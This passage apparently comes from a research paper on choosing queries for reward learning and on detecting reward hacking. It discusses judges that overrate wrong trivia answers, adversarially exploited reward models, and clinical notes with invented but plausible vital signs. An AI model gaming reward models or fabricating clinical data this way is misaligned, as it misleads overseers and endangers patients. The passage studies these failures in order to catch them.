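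The closest direct test is still Reddy and colleagues' work on small simulated tasks, where no type of query was the most useful in all of them. Lindner and colleagues make a related comparison in robot control. Their rule, which chooses queries that help tell the best candidate policies apart, matched or beat rules that reduce uncertainty about the whole reward function, with significantly fewer queries. The study measured the agents' performance relative to the number of queries, so it doesn't show whether the rule prevented reward hacking.

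Selecting responses by disagreement would probably have missed the errors in the trivia experiment, because both judges followed the same instruction to reward agreement and both overrated the wrong answers. By contrast, reward models that differed only in the order of their training data disagreed sharply about Adv-RM's worst responses. Selecting by novelty would probably have missed the invented vital signs, because a note with a made-up but plausible blood pressure looks much like an accurate one.

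Checking these predictions in the clinical experiment would take little extra work. Each extra rule would need only eight more labelled notes per seed, another rewrite of the instructions and another training run.
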